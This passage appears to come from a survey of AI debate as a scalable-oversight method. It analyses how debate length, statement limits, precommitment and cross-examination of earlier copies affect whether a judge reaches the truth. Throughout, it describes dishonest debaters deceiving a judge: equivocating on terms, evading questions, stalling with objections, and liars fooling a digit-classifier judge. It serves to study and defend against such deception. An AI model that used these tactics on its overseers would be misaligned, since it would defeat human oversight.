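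Each debater makes one argument per round. If the answer depends on at most N facts, N rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts without the other's help. The judge then knows the truth, and the true answer is the only optimal one. If the answer depends on N + 1 facts, a debate of N rounds can end with the largest possible error.

For example, suppose an aircraft may take off only if it has passed five inspections. The judge initially gives each inspection an even chance of success, independently of the others. In fact, all five were successful. Alice argues for take-off and reveals one success per turn, while Bob argues against it and spends his turns on irrelevant facts. Each inspection that Alice hasn't reached by the end halves the judge's belief that the aircraft may take off:

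| Rounds | Inspections revealed | Judge's final belief and equilibrium answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With three rounds, both debaters answer 0.25, although both know the true answer is 1. If Alice answered 1 and Bob answered 0.25, the judge's final belief would equal Bob's answer, and Alice would lose 0.75.

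Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs more arguments than the other. Showing that the answer is "yes" takes five turns, but if an inspection had failed, Bob could settle the matter in one by revealing it. Since all five inspections succeed in only one of the 32 possible worlds, the average error with three rounds is 0.75/32, or about 0.023. A designer who looked only at the average might not notice that the debate goes wrong whenever the aircraft may take off. Reversing the order of speaking wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the final belief is the same in both orders.

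The error can be larger if the judge expects inspections to fail. If the judge gave each one a 1% chance of success, the belief after four rounds would be 0.01 instead of 0.5. Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 by letting each fact take any value from 0 to 1 and requiring all of them to equal 1. Any single value has zero probability beforehand, so the judge's belief stays at 0 until the last fact is revealed.

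One round would be enough if Alice could claim that all five inspections succeeded and Bob had to name a failure. Glazer and Rubinstein's rule with unproven claims works this way. The number of turns needed therefore depends on what a turn can contain as well as on the question.

### When the last fact decides everything

In the inspection example, each extra round at least brings the judge closer to the truth, but this isn't true of every question. Suppose a lamp is off at first and five people may each have pressed its button once. The lamp is on now if an odd number of them did, which logicians call an exclusive-or. If each person was equally likely to press the button or not, a judge who learns what four of them did is no closer to knowing whether the lamp is on, because the fifth could still reverse the answer.

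With four rounds, neither debater can reveal all five facts alone, and the one who would do worse if the truth came out can refuse to help. The judge's belief therefore stays at one half, which is also the only optimal answer. The true answer is always 0 or 1, so the error is one half in every world, but adding a fifth round reduces it to zero.

The judge's belief can also swing back and forth. Suppose all five people pressed the button, but the judge thought beforehand that each had only a 1% chance of having done so. As the debaters reveal the presses, the judge's belief that the lamp is on changes as follows:

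| Presses revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the lamp is on | 5% | 96% | 3% | 98% | 1% | 100% |

After each revelation, the judge is confident that no more presses will come. As in the vacation debate, the judge's confidence is a poor guide to when to stop. If there are more presses than the debaters have turns to reveal, whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey call these debates unstable. Unlike the inspection problem, the designer can detect this one by reversing the order.

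### Objections that use up turns

A debater can also make more turns necessary. In Kovařík and Carey's third kind of difficult question, Bob can point out an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The passport objection to Bali could work like this, if Alice has to use a turn to answer it and her answer returns the judge's belief to what it was before the objection.

If an objection takes Bob one turn to raise and Alice one turn to answer, they use up turns at the same rate, but some objections take longer to answer. Suppose the debate has six rounds, Alice needs three turns to make her case, and each of Bob's objections takes two turns to answer. Alice needs five turns in total if Bob raises one objection and seven if he raises two. Bob can therefore win by using only two turns to object, because the judge runs out of patience before Alice finishes and decides based on a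 false impression.

Kovařík and Carey's result that N rounds suffice for N facts still holds here, but the objections and their answers count as relevant facts, and the designer may not know how many there are. A generous limit helps only if Bob runs out of objections, since otherwise he can use the extra turns to raise more.

Irving and colleagues point out that judges of competitive debates penalise speakers who leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. This rewards a debater for raising many weak objections. In AI debate, the rule that a debater can win by exposing one flaw would discourage false objections, but in Kovařík and Carey's model the objections are true. Alice can show that the passport delay doesn't matter, but not that Bob made it up. Whether Bob should lose for raising it depends on whether the judge considers it misleading. That may be hard to decide when many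 honest objections also have answers.

### Independent evidence

Extra turns matter much less when each argument is independent evidence for or against a claim. Kovařík and Carey give questionnaire answers from different people as an especially good example, and the pros and cons of buying a particular car as a reasonable approximation. Independent here means that if the judge knew whether the claim was true, learning one fact wouldn't help predict another.

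It is easiest to follow such a debate in log-odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, even odds are 0, and adding 1 doubles the odds. The strength of an argument is the logarithm of how many times likelier the fact is if the claim is true than if it is false. Arguments then simply add up:

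final log-odds = starting log-odds + strength of the arguments for − strength of the arguments against

Here, all strengths are positive numbers. Each debater reveals their strongest arguments whether they speak first or second, so optimal play always leads the judge to the same probability. The error in that probability depends on how much stronger one side's unused evidence is in total than the other's. If the two totals are equal, the error is zero, even if a lot of evidence is unused.

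An extra round doesn't always help, though. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, Alice has two arguments of strength 2, and Bob has one of strength 2 and two of strength 1. All the evidence cancels out, so the true log-odds are 0. One round gives 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. Two rounds give 4 − 3 = 1, or a probability of 67%, because Alice has used all her evidence while Bob still has one argument left. He uses it in the third round, which brings the judge back to 0.

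If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge may be able to stop early. Suppose the debate has four rounds, and Alice answers 80% and Bob 20%, so that Alice wins if the judge's final belief is above 50%. The judge again starts at even odds:

| After round | Alice's argument | Bob's argument | Log-odds | The most Bob can still subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
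| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

After the first round, Bob could still win. After the second, his remaining arguments have a strength of at most 1 each, so even if Alice adds nothing, the log-odds can't fall below 1. The judge can therefore stop halfway through without changing the winner. Bob has little reason to save his best argument, since the debate might end before he can use it.

The judge can also estimate how far the final belief might be from the truth. Suppose the debate lasts all four rounds, the log-odds end at 3, and the last argument on each side has a strength of 0.5. If the judge knows that only 12 facts are relevant, it can work out that four have not been presented and that together they can change the log-odds by at most 2, so the true probability is between 67% and 97%.

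These shortcuts depend on the evidence being independent. If Alice cites two newspapers that copied the same report, a judge who adds their strengths counts one piece of evidence twice. The exclusive-or example is the opposite case, in which individually uninformative facts settle the question when combined. A weak argument in the second round is then no guide to what might follow in the third.

### Proving that the debate is too short

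When a debate is too short to reach the truth, the best outcome is for an agent to say so and prove it. Irving and colleagues describe a debate of 100 moves about who wins a board game under best play. If the losing player can hold out for more than 100 moves, Alice can claim that the debate is too short to settle the question. The agents test her claim by playing the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, she has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play.

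Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷. Such long games don't matter if either player can avoid them without giving anything up, so it isn't enough for Alice to point out that they exist.

A smaller example, adapted from theirs, shows the difference. Alice wants a high final score and Bob wants a low one. They debate whether the score will be 4 or less under best play, but the debate allows only two moves, Alice's and then Bob's. In one version of the game, Bob can respond to any move of Alice's by ending the game with a score of 4 or 2. This proves that the answer is "yes", even though longer lines of play exist. In another version, Alice can move to a position where Bob must either end the game with a score of 10 or let her move again. He chooses to let her move, but the debate ends before she can.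 Her next move would have produced a score of 5, but she doesn't have to show this to prove that two moves can't settle the question.

The same rule would improve the inspection debate. With three rounds, Alice could answer that the question needs more time. Bob could refute her if an inspection had failed, but all five succeeded, and he would need five turns to prove it. The user would then learn that the question is still open instead of getting the answer 0.25. In the Bali debate, Bob could still raise objections to keep Alice from finishing her case. But if she can show that she has answers and only lacks the turns to give them, the judge has a reason to leave the question open instead of rejecting Bali.

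## How much one statement may contain

A limit on the number of turns does little to restrict a debate unless the designer also limits how much a debater can say in each turn. Debaters who can say more per turn often need fewer turns. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about counting prime numbers in which this trade-off is easy to calculate.

### Counting primes

Suppose the question is how many primes lie between 1 and 1,000,000. The right answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,499. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million, so the rules require Alice to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The correct subtotals are 41,538 and 36,960, which don't add up to her total, so she has to falsify at least one of them. Bob names a half with a false subtotal, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number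 is left. The judge tests that number and finds that Alice was wrong.

This takes 20 rounds, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. The judge only has to add pairs of subtotals and test one number. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have given correct subtotals throughout, and Bob could not have won.

Alice could also divide the range into more than two parts. If she makes k parts each time, the number of rounds is log(1,000,000)/log(k), rounded up:

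| Parts per round | Rounds | Subtotals in the whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Using ten parts instead of two saves 14 rounds and adds only 20 subtotals. Using a thousand saves another four rounds but adds another 1,940 subtotals. The judge has to add up all the subtotals, because otherwise Alice could give correct ones that don't match her false total. Most of this work is wasted, since Bob disputes only one part per round.

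Bob's statements stay short. He needs one binary digit to name one of two halves and about ten to name one of a thousand parts, so he needs about 20 digits in total however Alice divides the range.

Dividing the range differently doesn't help Bob if he knows only that the total is wrong. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the amount of computation needed to explore every branch is q^d, where q is the number of sub-claims per statement and d is the number of rounds. In the prime debate, this is about a million whether each statement has 2 sub-claims over 20 rounds, 10 over 6 rounds, or 1,000 over 2 rounds.

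Irving and colleagues expect debates about statistics, such as the average of a large data set, to work in the same way. But the debaters then have to describe each subset in terms the judge understands. "The numbers from 1 to 500,000" is short and clear, while a description of half the patients in a medical study might take up much of a statement.

### Long statements that the judge hardly reads

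A long statement takes the judge less work if the rules let the judge skip most of it. Suppose Alice writes a running total of the primes after every number from 1 to 1,000,000, and Bob points to one number. The judge reads the totals just before and after that number and tests whether the number is prime. If Alice's final total is wrong, the running total must go wrong at some number, and Bob can point there. One round is enough, and the judge doesn't have to add up a million entries.

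Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same approach works for any computation a circuit can carry out. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts her result or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's answer, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this is log₂(s) + 3 bits.

They also describe a debate with short statements. The debaters start at the circuit's output and take turns pointing to one of the current gate's two inputs, until they reach a bit of the original question that the judge can check. Each statement is one bit, but the judge reads all of them. For a circuit with a million gates and a longest chain of 1,000, the two debates compare as follows:

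| | Bits the debaters write | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per turn | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| One long statement and a pointer | About 1,000,020 | 23 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read only around 20, regardless of how complex the problem is. That figure leaves out a constant factor that depends on the problem. For a circuit with a trillion gates, their formula still gives only 43 bits.

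These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Alice can always write out the computation and Bob can always find the error. They also assume that the judge can understand one gate in isolation. The judge can do this for a circuit because everyone knows its layout, but a sentence from the middle of a long argument may make little sense without the sentences around it.

### One digit at a time

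Sometimes a single fact doesn't fit in one statement. For example, a debater may have room to say which city someone lives in but not the full address. Kovařík and Carey model this by treating each fact as a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each argument reveals the next digit of one fact. If the fact is 0.6, the judge learns from the first digit that it lies between 0.5 and 1, and from the second that it lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

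The answer is assumed to depend smoothly on the facts, with later facts mattering less. Changing the first fact from 0 to 1 can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, the third by at most L/8, and so on. For smaller changes, these limits shrink proportionally. L is therefore the most the answer could change if all the facts changed at once.

Either debater can then limit the error without the other's help by revealing one digit of fact 1, then one more digit each of facts 1 and 2, then of facts 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After 15 arguments, the judge knows five digits of the first fact, four of the second, down to one digit of the fifth. The remaining uncertainty about each of these facts can change the answer by at most L/64. All later facts together can change it by at most 2L/64, so the error is at most 7L/64.

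Kovařík and Carey state that the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. But the last step of their proof treats n/2ⁿ as if it were no larger than 1/2ⁿ, which is false when n is above 1. Without that step, the proof gives L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the largest whole number for which 1 + 2 + … + n is at most N:

| Rounds | Bound as stated | Bound without the faulty step |
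|---|---|---|
| 16 | L/16, or about 0.063L | 7L/64, or about 0.109L |
| 25 | L/32, or about 0.031L | L/16, or about 0.063L |
| 100 | L/1,024, or about 0.00098L | 15L/16,384, or about 0.00092L |

The stated bound is wrong for short debates. Suppose every digit of every fact is 1, the answer is L, the largest value the assumption allows, and the judge is almost certain beforehand that each digit is 0. In a one-round debate, Alice's best move is to reveal the first digit of the first fact, which raises the judge's estimate to about L/4. Bob reveals a digit of a fact that hardly matters. The error is then about 3L/4, which exceeds the stated bound of L/2. The bound does hold for long debates, and the main point is still correct that the judge can get close to the truth long before learning every fact.

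The result is much less useful if a later fact can determine the answer by itself. For example, if changing the fifth fact can change the answer from 0 to 1, L must be at least 32. The corrected bound then stays above 1, the largest possible error, until the 36th round.

If a statement could contain five digits instead of one, Alice could reveal the same 15 digits in three turns, and the judge would have no more to read from her, because she can choose the digits in advance whatever Bob says. In the prime debate, her next subtotals depend on which part Bob disputes. To save a round there, she has to give subtotals for every part he might dispute, which is why longer statements added a lot of reading.

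### Room for one piece of evidence

If a debater has several pieces of evidence but room for only one, the judge has to account for the debater choosing the most favorable one. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study a party who can prove some but not all of what they know. They show that, under certain circumstances, rules limiting the party's choice of what to disclose make disclosures more informative and improve decisions.

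A ranking of the evidence can have this effect even if every piece is equally good. Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and three critics have reviewed it. Each critic independently praises a good restaurant with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4. Alice has read all three reviews and wants the judge to go there, but she can show the judge only one review.

If any favourable review is enough, Alice can almost always produce one. The judge learns more by naming a critic beforehand and refusing to go if Alice doesn't show a favourable review from that critic:

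| What Alice must show | Judge goes if the restaurant is good | Judge goes if it is bad | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one favourable review | 99.2% | 78.4% | 39.6% |
| A favourable review by the named critic | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Any two favourable reviews | 89.6% | 35.2% | 22.8% |

The third row requires room for two reviews. The judge then does even better and no longer needs to restrict Alice's choice. Room for a third review wouldn't help, because two favourable reviews out of three are enough reason to go.

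If Alice can show only one review, the judge can also rank the critics and assume that she shows the highest-ranked favourable review she has. A favourable review from the first critic then makes the judge 67% confident that the restaurant is good. One from the second critic lowers the confidence to 40%, because it implies that the first critic's review was unfavourable, and one from the third lowers it to 18%. If Alice shows nothing, the judge infers that no critic praised the restaurant, and the confidence falls to about 4%. Alice wants the judge to be confident, so she has good reason to show her highest-ranked favourable review. As in Shin's model, silence reveals less if Alice might not have read the reviews.

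In a game that Irving and colleagues designed for people, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. The debaters can say whatever they like and draw rectangles to show the judge which part of the picture they mean, but each can reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. The revealed pixel is genuine, so neither debater can lie about it.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate what a picture of a cat shows. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob replies that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that if the green were grass, there would also be grass at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she has drawn. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel and Bob can't think of a plausible reply. Alice then reveals the pixel.

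One pixel is enough because the debaters rarely need to use it. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win immediately by revealing it. If he doesn't, he concedes that she is telling the truth. The judge can therefore learn the colours of many pixels without seeing any of them. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar game with a Wikipedia page and a limit of one word.

The evidence from this game is informal. Irving and colleagues played it on a prototype website and report that lying was extremely difficult as long as the debaters knew how to play. They left formal experiments for later, and they acknowledge that success with cats and dogs wouldn't convince a sceptic that debate works for complex moral questions. Disagreements are also unusually easy to settle in this game, since a colour needs no interpretation once the judge sees it.

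### The case for short statements

Irving and colleagues also want statements to be short for safety. A sufficiently capable AI system might talk a person into doing something dangerous, but they think one short sentence is unlikely to do this. If Alice needs many statements to manipulate the judge, Bob has several chances to win by pointing out what she is doing. This argument depends on how easily people can be manipulated, and it is weaker if Bob can't recognise the attempt in time. If the judge tends to favour longer statements, a length limit also keeps debaters from winning just by writing more.

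Short statements are also easier to check a few at a time. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive ones at once. In theory, such debates can still decide everything in PSPACE if each statement is long enough to repeat whatever the judge needs from earlier. In the prime debate, for example, the judge needs to know only the current range, Alice's total for it and her subtotals. Irving and colleagues warn that this way of judging feels less natural than following the whole debate, so people may make more mistakes.

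In another example, two debaters disagree about a proof that is thousands of pages long. Eventually, they agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are both unique. One of them, Alice, still denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows some basic mathematics can see that she is wrong without knowing what a functor is. But this works only if every term keeps the same meaning, and Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

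### Too short to be precise

Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2019, when they held debates between people about physics puzzles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. Under the rules the researchers eventually adopted, each debater had 250 characters per round for a claim and two to four supporting claims, and another 250 for objections. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

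In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. The argument has two steps, and "the iceberg" has to mean something different in each:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
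|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

No single reading of "the iceberg" made both steps true, but the dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater disputed by changing what the phrase meant. It could say the phrase meant only the ice when defending the first step, and the ice and the air when defending the second.

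The honest debater could explain the switch, but an explanation that Barnes and colleagues suggest takes about 220 of the 250 characters allowed per round, and they found that such explanations didn't work reliably. The judge can't simply penalise vagueness either, because an honest debater with so little space will also be vague. For example, "displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the amount of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and clarifying this might introduce other terms that also need explaining.

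The same problem can arise even in counting primes. In another example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. The supporting claim is that two of them are "between 5 and 10", which leaves three for the numbers up to 5. If "between" includes 5, both subtotals are correct, but they count 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second subtotal is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. Writing ">5 and ≤10" would remove the ambiguity with only a few extra characters, whereas the iceberg example needs a much longer definition.

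The rules let debaters save space by numbering a piece of text and referring to it later, so they could write that one numbered claim implies another. The judge then knows which text a debater is referring to, but may not know what it means.

A higher character limit would probably help, but it may not be enough. Barnes and colleagues note that the problem became more noticeable when the rules made debaters focus on one part of an argument, because a claim taken out of context is more ambiguous. In earlier debates, which allowed free-form statements of up to 350 characters, dishonest debaters could also avoid difficult questions by pretending not to understand them.

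Extra turns help only if the full description fits in the debate. Suppose Alice claims a false result for a long computation, and Bob looks for the faulty step by repeated halving, as in the PSPACE proof. Alice then has to describe the computer's memory at the start, middle and end of each part. She can spell out a memory of 100 binary digits, over several turns if necessary, but if the memory has a million digits and the whole debate has room for only 10,000, she can describe it only vaguely.

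The first halving still works. One set of midpoint contents follows from the start, and another would lead to Alice's false result. Bob can ask Alice for a digit on which the two sets differ, and he can work out from her answer which half to dispute. But after a few rounds, the descriptions of the start, midpoint and end are all vague, and each may fit an enormous number of possible contents. Whichever half Bob disputes, Alice may be able to interpret the midpoint so that half is correct. Bob can't rule out all these interpretations with a manageable number of questions, so Barnes and colleagues let him question copies of Alice who haven't heard the later part of the debate.

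## Commitments, cross-examination and recursion

A debater who hasn't said exactly what it means can wait for an objection and then choose a meaning that the objection doesn't refute. The simplest way to prevent this is precommitment, which requires debaters to state their positions before the exchange and forbids changing them later.

Suppose Alice and Bob can both see a picture of a 4, and Alice has to convince the judge that it shows some other digit. Bob has one part of the picture left to reveal. If he reveals the top, 9 looks more likely than 4 but 8 doesn't. If he reveals the bottom, 8 looks more likely than 4 but 9 doesn't. Alice wins either way if she can name her digit afterwards. If she has to name a digit at the start and picks 9, Bob reveals the bottom and wins. With precommitment, she needs one lie that works whatever Bob reveals, because she can't choose it after seeing his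 move.

### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only the debaters see the full image. Each debater names a digit, and they take turns revealing one pixel until the judge has seen four or six in total. They can reveal only pixels on the digit's white strokes. The judge scores each digit based on these pixels, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

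The judge is a small neural network. The researchers trained it to recognise digits from randomly chosen stroke pixels, then kept it fixed. They assigned one debater to name the true digit and the other to lie.

The debaters are search programs rather than trained networks. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations but concentrates on the promising ones. Before each move, a debater tries 10,000 continuations and uses the actual judge to score how each one ends. To find the best lie, the researchers played separate games for all nine false digits and let the liar win if any of them succeeded. They averaged three games for each lie, because taking the best of nine noisy results would otherwise overstate how well the liar does.

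In the version without precommitment, the liar doesn't have to name a digit. It wins if the judge gives any wrong digit the highest score.

| Pixels | Who goes first | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
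| 6 | Honest debater | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge's accuracy on random pixels is a reasonable baseline for debate with precommitment, even though the judge compares only two digits in such a debate. The judge is right on random pixels when the true digit outscores the nine others, and the honest debater likewise has to beat all nine lies.

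Going from four pixels to six raises the honest debater's win rate by 14.7 percentage points when the liar does not precommit, but by only 3.7 when it does. Precommitment adds 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. The honest debater therefore does better with four pixels and a committed liar than with six pixels and an uncommitted one. Irving and colleagues see this as an example of why short debates can be powerful in theory, since announcing an argument in advance leaves fewer arguments to cover.

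Precommitment also makes turn order less important. With four pixels, the honest debater gains 17.4 points from going second if the liar can still change its story, but only 2.9 if the liar is precommitted.

### Limits of the test

On roughly one image in ten, a liar could win with at least one wrong digit, even after committing to it and going first. An agent free to choose its digit would have a reason to lie about those images. The debate is therefore not truth-promoting in Kovařík and Carey's sense, which requires the right outcome in every case.

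In most successful lies, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters couldn't reveal black pixels. If they had been able to, an honest debater could have revealed a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

The debaters also had full access to the judge while choosing their moves, on the same images the researchers used for the results. The win rates therefore approximate what perfect debaters could achieve with this judge, but they are little evidence of whether self-play would produce such debaters. The debaters knew more than the judge, but nobody tested what happens when they also reason better. Most importantly, the debaters couldn't show false pixels, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which true ones to reveal.

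A debater using ordinary language can commit to more than an answer. In the debate about a proof thousands of pages long, Irving and colleagues have Alice claim that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. This commits her to accepting everything before that lemma, so if Bob defends it with an earlier theorem, she can't move the supposed mistake to that theorem.

### The rules of 2019

The OpenAI team that held debates about physics puzzles tried precommitment, among other remedies, because honest debaters in the early free-form debates often failed to make their opponents defend the weak part of an argument. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Barnes and colleagues found that debates remained unreliable even when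 very capable judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on them.

By the end of 2019, the team had settled on these rules:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both simultaneously write an argument of two to four supporting claims.
3. Both simultaneously object to parts of the other's argument, or to the way its parts fit together.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
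5. If there are challenged objections, the debate continues on one of them, which becomes the subject of a new round.
6. The debate ends when no challenged objection remains or it reaches a fixed number of rounds, called the depth limit.
7. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

Step 5 is the recursion. The rules respond to several problems that the team had noticed or feared:

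| Problem in free-form debates | Rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater ignores or deflects questions | It has to concede or challenge each objection |
| The judge loses track of which points have received an answer | Each new round is about one objection |
| Debaters keep repeating their most persuasive points | Only the last round counts |
| One debater decides how to approach the problem, and the other can only attack | Both make an argument, and both object |
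| Speaking first or last may be an advantage | Both write at the same time |

A fourth, less obvious problem is that a dishonest debater could break the question down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater seemed to do worse when it spent the debate attacking this breakdown instead of presenting its own.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a dispute over how many primes there are up to 20. The right answer is eight, but the dishonest debater says nine and might argue that there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10, and the dishonest debater challenges the objection. In the next round, the dishonest debater has to explain its count of five and says that two of those primes are between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects again, and the last round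 is about this claim alone. The judge can settle it by checking a few numbers.

This approach assumes that an argument fails if any part of it fails, which isn't true of every argument. If Alice supports a conclusion with ten pieces of weak evidence and Bob casts doubt on one, he could win the last round even though the other nine are enough. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob wins only if Alice was overconfident. Alice can also summarise how the evidence adds up, and Bob can challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but Irving and colleagues don't know whether it works in general.

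### Who chooses the branch

When several objections are in dispute, someone has to choose which one the next round covers. In the debate about counting primes up to a million, Bob chooses which half of the range to continue with. If Alice chose, she could put her whole error in one half and continue with the other, where her claims are all true.

The 2019 rules prevent this trick, because the next round has to be about a challenged objection and Bob won't object to a correct number. But Alice can object to a true claim of Bob's that is hard to explain. If he challenges her objection, she would want the next round to be about it.

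For example, suppose there are two challenged objections, and the honest debater would win a round about the first with probability 95% and a round about the second with probability 60%. Its chance of winning the debate is then 95% if it chooses which objection the round is about, 77.5% if a coin toss decides and 60% if its opponent chooses.

Barnes and colleagues left the question open and let the dishonest debater choose for now. This is a cautious way to test the rules, because rules that work with the worst chooser should work with any other. But a designer couldn't do the same when training AI systems, because nobody would know which debater was dishonest. The designer would have to let chance decide or give the choice to a debater based on its role.

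Concessions are also hard to interpret. If the debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, then under the instructions, the judge should assume that it would probably have accepted each objection after a debate. Barnes and colleagues are fairly sure that this assumption is wrong.

To see why, suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and its opponent raises a false objection that would succeed 20% of the time. Challenging the objection would lower the honest debater's chance to 80%. If conceding would lower it only to 85%, the debater does better to concede. The judge then assumes the objection was probably valid, although it would have rejected the objection four times out of five if the debater had challenged it. What the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

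### Believing what nobody refutes

The judge also needs a rule for claims that neither debater disputes. Under the 2019 instructions, the judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest. If both accept a claim, the judge can therefore treat it as true, and if one debater exposes the other as a liar, the liar should lose.

Research in economics gives this approach some support. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study informed speakers who send messages in turn to a decision-maker and can prove only some of what they claim. The decision-maker may know very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies, but if it knows that they want conflicting decisions, it needs surprisingly little proof to reach full and correct conclusions, because some speaker always has an incentive to correct a mistaken one. An earlier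 working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, gives trials and political debates as examples of settings where speakers care about the decision and not about the facts themselves.

The simplest rule of this kind is to believe a claim unless the other side refutes it. Suppose ten crates have been in a flood, and the judge has to decide how many are damaged. Alice owns the crates and wants a high number, while Bob insures them and wants a low one. The judge accepts Alice's number unless Bob disproves it, in which case the judge decides on zero. If Bob can disprove every exaggeration, Alice does best to give the true number.

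Neither of them has to prove that number. If Alice says six crates are damaged, Bob only has to produce five undamaged ones. Glazer and Rubinstein's rule for unproven claims works the same way, and so does the one-pixel limit in the cat-and-dog game. But if Bob can't disprove an exaggeration, the judge accepts it.

The judge's assumption that one debater is honest may be false, especially early in training. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change optimal play. If an honest debater beats every dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy regardless of how the judge treats two liars. But the false assumption could still make training harder. If the judge rewards complete honesty but doesn't reliably reward being a little less dishonest, two lying debaters may never learn to be more honest.

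### Questioning an earlier copy

The team used cross-examination to address the problem of ambiguity. Instead of making an argument, a debater may ask about something its opponent wrote earlier. The question goes to a copy of the opponent in the state it was in just after writing that statement. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters. The debater can question roughly ten copies and show the judge whichever answer it likes, so the judge doesn't have to read the others.

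The copies can't communicate with each other, and they don't know what happened later in the debate. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater changed what "the iceberg" meant depending on which step its opponent attacked. A copy from the start of the debate doesn't know which step that will be. The honest debater can therefore ask several copies whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air inside it:

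- If they usually say that it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water.
- If they usually say that it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
- If the dishonest debater later uses a different meaning, the honest debater shows the judge the earlier answer.

The dishonest debater must therefore commit to a meaning at the start or contradict itself in front of the judge. If each early copy gives a particular answer more than half the time, ten questions have a more than 99.9% chance of producing that answer at least once.

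The same method works in the prime debate. When asked to define "between 5 and 10", the dishonest debater says it means above 5 and up to 10, so the honest debater attacks the claim that this range contains two primes.

A copy can also refuse to answer clearly. Barnes and colleagues expect this to have limited use, because a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. They admit that combining evasion with inconsistency might still defeat the rule. They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured win rate.

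Letting a debater choose among ten answers also hurts honest opponents. If copies of an honest debater misunderstand a question 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time. The dishonest debater can then show the judge only the wrong answer. The judge could ask to see all ten answers, but would then have more to read.

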